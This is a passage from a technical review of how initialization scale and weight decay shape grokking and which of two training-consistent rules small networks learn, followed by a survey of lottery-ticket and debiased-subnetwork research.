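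They also removed the delay in transformers learning arithmetic, where researchers had first seen it. They reduced the starting weights by 20% and held the weight norm constant during training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. Because the experiment also constrained training, it doesn't show that smaller starting weights alone would have been enough.

### Grokking without weight decay

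*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. A two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 after training on 90% of the addition table. Its test accuracy rose late even though its weight norm increased during training, so shrinking weights can't explain every case of grokking.

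"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" proposes that the network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training data as well as its initial features allow, and generalizes later, when it changes those features. The paper analyzes this in a network trained to output the square of one particular combination of the inputs. Each neuron's output was proportional to its input, plus a small squared term. Early in training, the network relied on the proportional term, which reduced the training error but raised the test error. Its weights then gradually aligned with the right combination, and the test error fell.

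Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes it lazy, much as large starting weights do, because smaller weight changes are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues could lengthen the delay or eliminate it by changing only this multiplier. This worked on the digits, the network-reproduction task and a one-layer transformer learning addition. In the limit of a very large multiplier, the network never changed its features and its final test error was high.

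They also varied how well the initial features suited the task. Less suitable features lengthened the delay but lowered the final test error, because the network had to replace them. Starting weights that look better early in training can therefore lead to a worse final model.

The evidence from transformers is less certain. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by the square of the multiplier to keep early training equally fast at every setting. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction suits squared error and plain gradient descent. Transformers usually train with a different loss and with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. In their transformers, larger multipliers delayed generalization when they applied the correction, but smaller multipliers delayed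 it when they kept the learning rate fixed. The features also changed throughout training, so these networks had no clear lazy phase.

Grokking doesn't always require a change of features either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, where the features are fixed. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) adds that the delay can be inversely proportional to weight decay whether or not the features change, so we can't tell from that relationship in Liu and colleagues' data which mechanism caused the delay.

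### A proof that the switch can be sudden

Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that large starting weights and weak weight decay can together make a network switch late and sharply from one solution to another. Their theorem applies to smooth networks whose initial output is zero and whose output scales by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c.

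Suppose the weights start at α times some fixed values and the weight decay is λ. Weight decay shrinks this factor to αe^(−λt) after time t. While the factor is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy even though its norm is falling. The factor reaches 1 at time

t = (1/λ)·ln α

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for very large α, the network still behaves like a model with fixed features shortly before this time. Shortly after it, the weights meet the mathematical conditions for a smallest-norm solution, although a solution with a smaller norm may still exist. In an experiment on addition modulo 97, the jump in test accuracy came later as the starting scale increased from 1 to 100.

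The diagonal network from the previous section shows how this works. Weight decay shrinks each p and m by the same percentage, so the network behaves at time t as if it had started from αe^(−λt) instead of α. If the decay is weak, the network fits the data first and then moves slowly through the solutions that smaller and smaller starts would have selected. For the training example (2, 1) with a target of 2, the output on the new input (0, 1) changes as follows:

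| λt | Output if α = 10 | Output if α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0, just after fitting | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2.3 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 6.9 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If the true rule is x₁, the correct output is 0. Both networks' outputs approach 0, but the network with larger starting weights takes longer. Without weight decay, each network's output would stay at its value in the first row.

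If the true rule is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, the correct output is 0.4, and the network that starts from α = 10 gets it right at first but wrong later. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking" and demonstrate it in a larger diagonal network trained on 32 examples. That network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

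### Does the weight norm determine the delay?

If the weight-size explanation is right, similar networks should generalize when their weights reach similar sizes. Manir and Rupa found some support for this in five networks with 512 neurons per layer that differed in architecture, weight decay and activation function. Their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps, but their typical weight sizes at generalization were similar, with a mean of 0.0219 and a standard deviation of 0.0032. The individual values ranged from 0.0160 to 0.0254, and each came from a single run. A network with 256 neurons per layer generalized at 0.0695, so the value is not universal.

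A similar norm in each run doesn't show that the norm causes generalization, so Truong, Doan and colleagues controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). They first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 in the ordinary way and recorded the norm at which the networks generalized. In new runs, after the network had memorized its training set, they rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value, using 16 seeds for each setting.

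| Norm, as a multiple of its value in ordinary training | Median steps to generalization |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so none of these values was a threshold they had to cross. But the delay roughly doubled with each 0.1 increase in the multiple, up to about 1.25. At 1.30, no network generalized in the first 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a norm this large prevents generalization.

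The same experiments suggest that small starting weights don't always help. When Truong and colleagues reduced the starting weights and then trained normally, the weight norm returned to its usual course and the network generalized no sooner. Rescaling the weights once, after memorization, changed the time to generalization by no more than about 15%. Large starting weights can still cause a delay, because weight decay needs time to shrink them.

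The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture and the task. Many transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the network's signals so that the size of most weights no longer affects the output. In a transformer with these layers, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. On another task, whose answer depended on a few bits of a longer string, holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay.

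The norm can be a poor indicator of whether a network has generalized. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits, starting from eight times the standard scale. When they trained networks of the same depth on training sets of two sizes, the norms followed almost the same path, but test accuracy did not. Test accuracy followed changes in the features more closely, often rising as the features came to vary in fewer independent directions. This result doesn't rule out an effect of the norm on when networks generalize. Liu and colleagues had already found that networks generalize over a wider range of norms when they have more training data.

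*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the norm alone does not explain the delay. In some runs, an extra training signal encouraged the network to represent numbers in a way that suits the task. This raised the norm to two or three times its usual value but produced the earliest generalization in the study, though other runs stalled. When the researchers imposed the same sequence of norms on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalized within the time allowed. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), found that ordinary training was just as fast as training with the extra signal if the norm was held at its best value. The extra signal made training less sensitive to the norm.

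Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the weight norm in 14 runs with a clear delay between memorization and generalization. The norm always fell during the delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. Its value at memorization was almost uncorrelated with how long generalization took, but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. None of the runs varied the scale of the starting weights, so they give evidence about the norm's role during training but do not directly test the choice of starting weights.

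### Learning a rule later or learning a different rule

It is easy to confuse the claim that the scale of the starting weights affects how soon a network learns the general rule with the claim that it affects which rule the network has when training ends.

For modular addition with weight decay, most of the evidence supports only the claim that the starting scale affects when a network generalizes. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 53 from starting weights of different sizes. The delay grew almost in proportion to the starting scale, faster than the logarithmic formulas above predict, but the values in the trained embedding always formed two groups, near 0.4 and −0.4. However, test accuracy remained much lower with an extreme start, in which every weight lay between 1.6 and 2.

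Modular addition is also a poor test of the claim about selection, because the addition table is finite and all networks that fill it in correctly give the same answer to every possible question. These networks may still use different algorithms, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which changes to the initialization and architecture led to such differences. But a designer who cares only about the answers has no reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

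The starting scale can determine the final rule if nothing moves the network away from the first solution it finds. This happens in the diagonal network without weight decay and in Kumar and colleagues' limit of a very large output multiplier. But networks can sometimes leave that solution without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues' networks eventually learned modular addition perfectly without it, though the change was more gradual.

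If generalization is delayed until after training stops, the effect is the same as if the network had learned a different final rule. If Manir and Rupa had stopped their addition run at step 10,000, their network would have answered every training sum correctly but got most of the others wrong. A smaller training set makes this more likely. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table increased the time to generalization by 40–50%.

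A common safeguard is to stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. In Power and colleagues' division run, that loss rose from about step 100 until step 100,000 before it fell again, so stopping at the first rise would have kept the memorizing network. In a case of misgrokking, stopping early would keep the better solution.

A designer can shorten the delay with stronger weight decay, but only up to a point. In one of Manir and Rupa's networks, the best weight decay setting gave an average delay of about 25,000 steps, and doubling the weight decay prevented the network from fitting even the training data.

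In all these experiments, the researchers could see the switch because the memorizing solution failed on held-out examples. If two rules agreed on both the training data and the held-out examples, a network could switch from one to the other without any change in training or held-out accuracy.

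## Experiments in which starting scale decides between two rules

A task can show whether the starting scale favors one of two known rules if the rules agree on all the training data and disagree on some new input. Modular addition is not such a task, but researchers have built several for small transformers.

### Composing two steps or ignoring their order

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences of nine tokens, the symbols that such a network reads. Two neighboring tokens in each sequence were "anchors". The number just before them was the key, x, and the other numbers were irrelevant. Each anchor had its own arithmetic step:

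| Anchor | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Add 5 |
| 2 | Add 1 |
| 3 | Subtract 2 |
| 4 | Subtract 8 |

The correct answer usually came from applying the two steps in turn, so a key of 23 with the anchors (1, 2) gave 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. In training, 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of anchors followed this rule. For the pair (3, 4), the two steps give x − 10, where x is the key, but the researchers deliberately labeled it x − 6. They left the last pair, (4, 3), out of the training data.

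After training, Zhang and colleagues tested the network on (4, 3). If it has learned the four steps separately and composes them, its answer is x − 10. If it treats a pair the same way in either order, its answer is x − 6, the same as for (3, 4). With a key of 50, the two answers are 40 and 44. They call the first solution reasoning-based and the second memory-based.

Both solutions can fit all the training data, although the reasoning solution has to store (3, 4) as an exception. The memorizing solution also reflects a real pattern, because the order of the anchors makes no difference for any pair that appears in both orders in training. The researchers note that (4, 3) has no natural correct answer, so calling x − 10 the better answer is the designer's choice.

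They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and

standard deviation = width^(−γ)

Here the width is the number of inputs to a layer, and γ is the initialization rate. A higher γ means smaller starting weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, which is the embedding size in these networks, the standard deviation is about 0.17 at γ = 0.3, 0.05 at γ = 0.5, and 0.008 at γ = 0.8. Many default initialization schemes correspond to γ = 0.5.

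A two-layer network started at γ = 0.5 learned the memorizing solution, and one started at γ = 0.8 learned the reasoning solution. Deeper networks followed the same pattern, except that they did badly even on familiar pairs with new inputs when their starting weights were very large. GPT-2, a standard language-model architecture, showed the same trend over a narrower range of γ.

For each seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and recorded the highest accuracy that any of them gave for each rule, then averaged over three seeds. These results therefore show which rule a network can learn at a given scale with a favorable learning rate, and a single run could turn out differently.

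The two kinds of network also worked differently inside. Transformers use an operation called attention to move information between positions in a sequence. In the memorizing networks, the first attention layer merged the two anchors, so the network represented (3, 4) and (4, 3) almost identically, and the second layer added the key. In the reasoning networks, the first layer brought the key to each anchor separately, so the network could work out each step individually before the second layer combined them.

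Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of scale by how much the network has to store for each solution. Composition requires four steps, ignoring the order requires ten mappings (one for each unordered pair), and pure memorization requires an entry for every combination of key and anchors. Small weights have to grow before the network can fit the data, and the researchers propose that the weights grow only as much as needed for the solution that requires the least storage. In networks with small starting weights, many neurons ended up with similar incoming weights, and the embeddings of the numbers lined up in numerical order. Networks with large starting weights showed neither pattern. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that storage requirements determined which solution the networks learned.

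In a follow-up, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, left both orders of the last pair out of training, so no label contradicted the composition rule. They kept weight decay fixed and found three outcomes:

| Starting weights | Familiar pairs, new inputs | Unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Poor | Poor |
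| Medium | Good | Poor |
| Small | Good | Good |

An ordinary test on familiar pairs can't distinguish the last two rows. Near the small end of the medium range, the networks usually gave the same wrong answer for both orders of the unseen pair. They had learned that order doesn't matter without learning the individual steps.

In the 2024 experiments, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also made the reasoning solution more likely at γ = 0.5. In the tests on more realistic data, the researchers compared small starting weights and strong weight decay with large starting weights and weak weight decay. On COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas, both settings scored over 99% on ordinary test sentences but differed considerably on new kinds of sentence. Because weight decay changed along with the starting weights, we can't tell how much the starting weights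 contributed to that difference.

### How small weights can favor a rule early in training

The storage explanation doesn't describe how gradient descent finds the solution that needs less storage. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) looked for an answer in the first stage of training in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a number, the key, was followed by other numbers, called anchors. Anchors 11 to 20 added their own value to the key, so a key of 50 followed by 12 and 15 had the answer 77. For anchors 1 to 10, the researchers picked a random answer for each combination of key and anchors, so the network could only memorize it.

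At γ = 0.3, the network learned the sums and the random answers at nearly the same speed. Its loss on sums with an unseen pair of anchors hardly changed, so it had apparently memorized the sums too. At γ = 0.8, it learned the sums, including those with unseen pairs, much sooner than the random answers.

Yao and colleagues trace this difference to the tokens' embeddings. When all the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost the same for every input, so the first updates to a token's embedding depend mainly on which answers occur with that token. Answers that occur with anchor 20 are on average 9 higher than those that occur with anchor 11, so the two embeddings soon move apart. The random-answer anchors all occur with the same spread of answers, so their embeddings get nearly the same updates and stay similar. The network can't treat these anchors differently until their embeddings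 separate.

To check this, the researchers drew the random answers from a range that depended on the key and the anchors. The network still had to memorize each answer, but it learned them much faster. Small starting weights therefore seem to favor any task in which different tokens tend to occur with different answers, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

They also trained GPT-2 from small starting weights on a mixture of logic exercises and simple children's stories. The loss fell faster on the logic exercises. Early in training, the embeddings of the logic tokens were also more distinct, with an average similarity of 0.123, compared with 0.531 for the story tokens (1 would mean that all embeddings point in the same direction). This fits the explanation, but computer-generated logic exercises are repetitive and may be easier to predict than stories at any starting scale.

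### When weight decay has to act

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) asked when during training the pressure toward small weights matters. In Ali's version of the anchor task, each of eight anchors applied its own fixed, random shuffle to 16 keys. The network trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors and had to work out the other 19 by combining two shuffles.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs was only 13–17% at every starting scale that Ali tried. The starting scale alone was not enough to produce the reasoning solution in this task. Ali then applied weight decay during only part of a run of 20,000 steps, with the starting weights at 0.8 times a common default:

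| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15% |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |
| 0–5,000 | 15% |
| 100–5,100 | 61% |
| 400–5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000–20,000 | 74% |

Ali concludes that weight decay has no effect in the first quarter of training, because neither solution has developed enough for it to favor one. The table doesn't quite support this. The window from step 0 to 5,000 failed and the window from step 400 to 5,400 succeeded, though they share 4,600 steps. Either strong weight decay did harm in the first 400 steps, or the 400 steps after step 5,000 were especially important. Ali's theory predicts failure if weight decay ends before the critical period begins, around step 200 to 500, but in the failed window it continued until step 5,000. Each result is also an average over only three or four seeds.

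The results on starting scale differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. With well-timed weight decay, all 12 seeds reached the reasoning solution when the starting weights were 1.1 times the default, with an average accuracy of 97%. When the weights were half the default, only 8 of 12 seeds got more than half of the unseen pairs right. At the width of Ali's network, γ is about 0.48 for the larger scale and 0.67 for the smaller.

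Ali's explanation is that composition uses the product of two layers' weights, so halving the starting weights makes the reasoning solution grow about four times more slowly at first but doesn't change the speed of memorization. The mechanism Yao and colleagues describe suggests another reason. In the shuffling task, every anchor occurs equally often with every answer, so small starting weights don't help the network tell the anchors apart early.

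The effect of timing depends on the task and the network. With four layers, applying weight decay only in the middle windows of training gave an average accuracy of about 50%, compared with 15% for constant weight decay. In modular addition, however, constant weight decay produced grokking sooner, at about step 700, compared with step 3,500 when Ali applied it only from 10% to 60% of the way through training.

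### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of steering in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to read 16 different whole numbers in random order and output them from smallest to largest. Each layer had a single attention head, so it performed one attention operation at a time. Every run used the same training data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

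All the networks in the main comparison learned to sort random lists of 16 items perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, because they had learned a single-stage solution that doesn't need that layer. Others had learned a two-stage solution that relies on it, and they got almost no lists right.

On longer lists, the two-stage networks continued to sort almost perfectly and the single-stage networks failed. The reason lies in the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted list. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is

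(N + 1)/(K + 1)

For 16 numbers up to 128, the average gap is about 7.6. It falls to about 2 for 64 numbers and to exactly 1 for all 128. The single-stage networks couldn't reliably distinguish numbers that were very close together. They failed even at the training length of 16 if the numbers were consecutive, so the two algorithms gave different outputs on those lists. Such lists almost never occur at random, so an ordinary test didn't include them and the networks' measured accuracy was still 100%.

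In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handled small gaps between consecutive numbers and the second handled larger ones. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most of these networks still found the next number if it was exactly one higher, but they could no longer sort whole lists. The first layer also appears to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search. On lists eight times the training length, the first attention layer gave substantial weight to about 3 candidates in the two-stage networks and about 9 in the single-stage ones.

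To steer the networks toward one solution, Gatmiry and colleagues changed the starting scale of one layer relative to the other. They trained 100 seeds for each setting:

| Layer 1 scale | Layer 2 scale | Networks with the two-stage solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

When the layers' starting weights had equal scales, the random seed determined which algorithm a network learned. Making one layer's starting weights 20–30% larger was enough to override the seed in every run. A few of the networks steered this way relied too much on the second layer and did worse on long lists, so a larger imbalance isn't always better.

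The difference also doesn't seem to be a delay like the one seen in grokking. None of the networks in a related set of 775 with various embedding sizes switched from one solution to the other between 60,000 and 100,000 training steps, although 16 lost the ability to sort.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops useful structure first, because larger weights make the gradients larger early in training. If the first layer starts with larger weights, it may solve the task before the second layer contributes anything. In single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never focused on the number that the network output next, which suggests that training did little to make that layer useful.

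This is consistent with the earlier result that the layer with smaller weights learns faster, because that result applies to layers whose weights multiply each other. A transformer layer instead adds its output to a running total. It contains several sets of weights that multiply each other, so enlarging the whole layer makes the slopes inside it steeper.

Changing both layers' scales together gave much less control over which solution the networks learned. With very small starting weights, each solution appeared about half the time, and with very large ones, almost every network learned the single-stage solution. Between these extremes, the more common solution varied irregularly with scale.

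The balance that works may also depend on the size of the task and the network. At equal scales, nearly all networks learned the single-stage solution when the numbers went up to 64, and most learned the two-stage solution when they went up to 512. When the researchers increased the embedding size from 32 to 80, the share of two-stage networks fell from 100% to 0%.

Starting scale also influenced deeper networks, but less consistently. When all four layers started at the same scale, every network needed at least two of its attention layers. When the researchers halved the starting scale of the last three layers, 14 of 50 networks needed only their first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, and the others succeeded.

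### The better solution depends on the task

In sorting, the more complicated solution generalizes better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to find the smallest number in a list, both kinds of solution appeared again, but this time the simpler, single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers in the list were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks were more accurate on such lists but less accurate on lists with repeated numbers. Repeats are hard because the attention weights on all the copies add up. If the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum gets more total weight only if a₁ − a₂ > ln n. The researchers suggest that the extra layer helps produce this larger difference.

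They also trained networks to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 25, 10 and 1 and a target of 38, the remainders are 13, 3, 2, 1 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better when there were more kinds of coin, but the relationship was weaker and many networks fell between the two types.

These results make a general recipe for starting weights unlikely, at least for this kind of choice. A larger second layer is the right setting for sorting, but if it has the same effect in minimum-finding, it would lead to the worse solution there. A preference for simple solutions would lead to the better solution in minimum-finding but the worse one in sorting. Which solution is better depends on the mistakes each one makes on the inputs the network will receive after training.

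Gatmiry and colleagues knew which sorting solution they wanted because they had already trained many networks and tested them on longer lists. A designer who can run such a test could also train several networks and keep the best one. With equal starting scales, training from ten seeds would give about a 95% chance of at least one two-stage network. Setting the scales to favor one solution avoids most of those training runs, but the designer still needs the test to learn which solution to favor.

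### From small tasks to large models

These experiments are strong evidence that starting weights can decide between two rules that fit the same training data. The sorting result is especially convincing because the data order was fixed, each setting had 100 seeds and the effect was complete. However, with two attention heads per layer instead of one, even the single-stage networks sorted longer lists correctly. Large language models have many heads per layer, so this particular failure may not occur in them.

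*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on larger models. The researchers trained language models with 0.9 billion and 2.4 billion weights, using smaller starting weights and ten times the usual weight decay. Together, these changes raised the smaller model's score on a set of school mathematics problems, measured after fine-tuning, from 21.8 to 40.2, and the larger model's from 52.8 to 63.8. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the gains were 4.6 and 3.4 points.

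Most of this improvement probably came from the weight decay. In models with 180 million weights, the researchers varied the two settings separately. The average benchmark scores included these:

| γ | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 35.2 |

Smaller starting weights raised scores by about two or three points when weight decay was absent or weak. With strong weight decay, they made almost no difference, even though the starting weights differed by a factor of several hundred between the top and bottom rows. The weight norms also ended up at similar values. In the 2.4-billion-weight model with strong weight decay, γ = 0.58 and γ = 1 gave average scores of 50.9 and 50.4, and the smaller starting weights made training unstable.

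Hang and colleagues varied the scale of the whole network, which was also a poor way to control which rule the sorting networks learned. Their results therefore don't rule out an effect of the layers' relative scales. You also can't tell from benchmark scores which rule a model has learned, because a model can improve by learning the same rule more accurately.

To repeat the sorting experiment on a language model, a designer would need two candidate rules and inputs on which the rules give different answers. In the small tasks, the researchers had both because they designed the tasks or could examine how the trained networks worked. A designer could first look for a useful setting in a small model, but it might not carry over to a larger model, since the rule the sorting networks tended to learn switched when the embedding size went from 32 to 80.

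## Lottery tickets: what a particular random draw contributes

When both layers of the sorting networks started at the same scale, the random draw determined which algorithm a network learned, and nobody could tell which from the starting weights. Researchers studying "lottery tickets" look for the part of a random draw that matters by removing most of the weights and checking whether the rest still train well.

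### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure:

1. Draw random starting weights for a full-size network and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero. The record of which weights stay is called a mask.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network on the same data.

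They usually repeated steps 2 to 4, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, because this produced smaller networks that still trained well. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights. The result is a winning ticket if it matches the full network's test accuracy without more training steps.

One of the networks tested had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. A winning ticket with 21% of those weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. At 13.5%, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it didn't drop back to the full network's level until 3.6%. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

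To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new values from the same distribution. When the digit network was pruned to 21% of its weights, the redrawn version took 2.5 times as long to train as the winning ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. Both versions fit the training data perfectly, so the gap in accuracy was a difference in generalization. The weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so their original values were not already close to their trained values.

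The advantage of the original draw depends on how many weights are left. In two of the CIFAR-10 networks, moderately pruned versions with redrawn weights kept or improved their accuracy, so the mask helped by itself. Frankle and Carbin also confirmed a finding by Zhuang Liu and colleagues that VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80% of them, restart from new random values and still match the full network. The original values made a clear difference only after heavier pruning.

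*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found similarly mixed results in networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Winning tickets did best in every setting, but in two image networks, redrawn weights gave comparable accuracy, and so did a random mask that kept the same share of weights in each layer. Much of those tickets' success therefore came from how many weights each layer kept. In a small vision transformer, the original tickets had a larger advantage.

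Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks train easily because they contain so many subnetworks that at least one is likely to have good starting weights. They didn't test this. If it's right, one random draw of a full-size network's weights should be about as good as another for learning the task, but different draws might still lead the network to learn different rules.

### In larger networks, the draw alone doesn't settle the outcome

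The original procedure had trouble with larger networks. At the usual learning rate, it found no winning tickets in VGG-19 unless the learning rate started at zero and rose over the first 10,000 steps. In a 20-layer network, even this gradual increase didn't help at the usual rate.

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reset the remaining weights to their values from a point 0.1% to 7% of the way through training (steps 30 to 2,100 in a run of 30,000), instead of their starting values. This worked on deeper networks. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), follow-up work used the same kind of reset to find winning tickets in transformers. Frankle concludes in his thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, that tickets found this way still rely on both the mask and the values of the weights.

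One clue to why a few hundred steps would matter comes from training two copies of a network from the same weights but with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. Researchers then mix the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If every mixture is about as accurate as the two copies, the copies have ended up in the same region of good solutions. In an experiment described in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), copies of large image networks ended up in the same region if they shared the first part of training. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) adds that winning tickets pass this test, whereas mixtures of other sparse subnetworks are much less accurate.

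So in these networks, the starting weights and early training together determine the region, and the order of the examples matters much less after that. A designer who controls only the starting weights may not control the outcome.

*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) attributes this to the training procedure. Small random batches add noise to training, which is stable from the start if the batches are large enough. The paper hypothesizes that every network contains winning tickets and that the search misses them when training is too noisy. This fits the earlier finding that large batches preserve the influence of the starting weights.

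The mixing test compares accuracy on inputs similar to the training data, though, so it can't show when training fixes which of two rules a network will learn if both fit that data.

### Masks on untrained weights

Besides picking out weights that will train well, a mask can make a network perform well while its remaining weights keep their random starting values, as Zhou and colleagues found in 2019 and Ramanujan and colleagues in 2020. Ramanujan and colleagues' method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, not the weights. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) reports that other researchers later proved that such "strong lottery tickets" exist in networks without biases (constants added to a neuron's input), and extends the proof to networks with biases.

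It may seem that the right rule was in the random weights all along. In a sense it was, but so were the wrong ones. Suppose that in the two-input model, each input reaches the output through four connections whose weights add up:

| Input | Random weights |
| --- | --- |
| First | 0.9, −0.7, 1.1, 0.4 |
| Second | 1.3, −0.2, 0.7, −1.1 |

Keeping only 0.9 and 1.1 gives the model effective weights of (2, 0), and keeping only 1.3 and 0.7 gives (0, 2). Both masks give the correct output of 2 on the training example (1, 1). If the first input is the truth and the second is what the labeler believes, this single draw contains both the honest rule and the imitative one, and the mask determines which one the model uses.

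A mask can also hold a lot of information, since there are about 2^197,000 ways to keep 21% of 266,000 weights. Searching for a good mask is therefore a form of training. Frankle and Carbin make a similar point about ordinary winning tickets. Their procedure uses the training data heavily to find the mask, so the mask probably encodes an inductive bias suited to that task.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) gives an example from a small network whose neurons represent clauses of a logical rule through recognizable patterns of weights. The mask kept the largest 25% of the first layer's trained weights. When the researchers applied it to the weights from before that training, many of the useful patterns appeared immediately because the other weights were gone. The mask had therefore put part of the solution into the ticket's starting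 weights. Training the remaining weights then raised accuracy from 85.6% to 96.3%.

Newer methods try to find the mask sooner. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) freezes the weights early in training and searches for the whole mask at once. This could save a lot of computation, but the search still needs data and an objective that defines a good mask.

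### Subnetworks that rely less on a misleading cue

The experiments so far measured how well a subnetwork learns a task. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021), Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues asked whether a subnetwork can follow a different rule from the full network. They colored handwritten digits so that color correlated with the digit in training, and the network came to rely on color. They found a subnetwork inside it that relied on the digit's shape and did better than the full network when the colors changed.

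Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues found that subnetwork by searching with data distributed like the test images, in which color was no longer a reliable guide. This is good evidence that the subnetwork exists, but a designer who had such images could have trained the network on them instead.

They also proposed a method that doesn't need such images. It trains the full network, searches for a mask, and retrains the subnetwork from its original starting weights. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this method with a search that used only the biased training data. On colored digits, where the cue pointed to the wrong answer in 0.5% of the training examples, the method scored 60.98% on a balanced test, compared with 62.36% for ordinary training. In the paper's other comparisons on digits, photographs and faces, it was never more than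 2.5 points better than ordinary training.

In the two-input model, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Removing either weight lowers the output on the training example to 1, so the training data can't determine which one to remove. For a similar linear classifier with many misleading inputs, Park and colleagues proved that keeping those inputs' weights lowers a bound on the training error, as long as the inputs predict the label in training. The search therefore tends to keep these weights. This advantage disappears if examples that contradict the misleading inputs are common enough to cancel the correlation.

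Their own method guesses which examples contradict the cue. It first trains a network that leans heavily on whatever is easiest to learn, then treats that network's mistakes as the contradicting examples and gives them extra weight. Accuracy on the colored digits rose to 93.41%. A separate comparison, with 1% contradicting examples and a different optimizer, shows how much of the improvement came from removing weights:

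| Removed weights | Extra weight on contradicting examples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 43.1% |
| Yes | Only when choosing the mask | 50.3% |
| No | When training | 73.2% |
| Yes | When choosing the mask and training | 84.8% |

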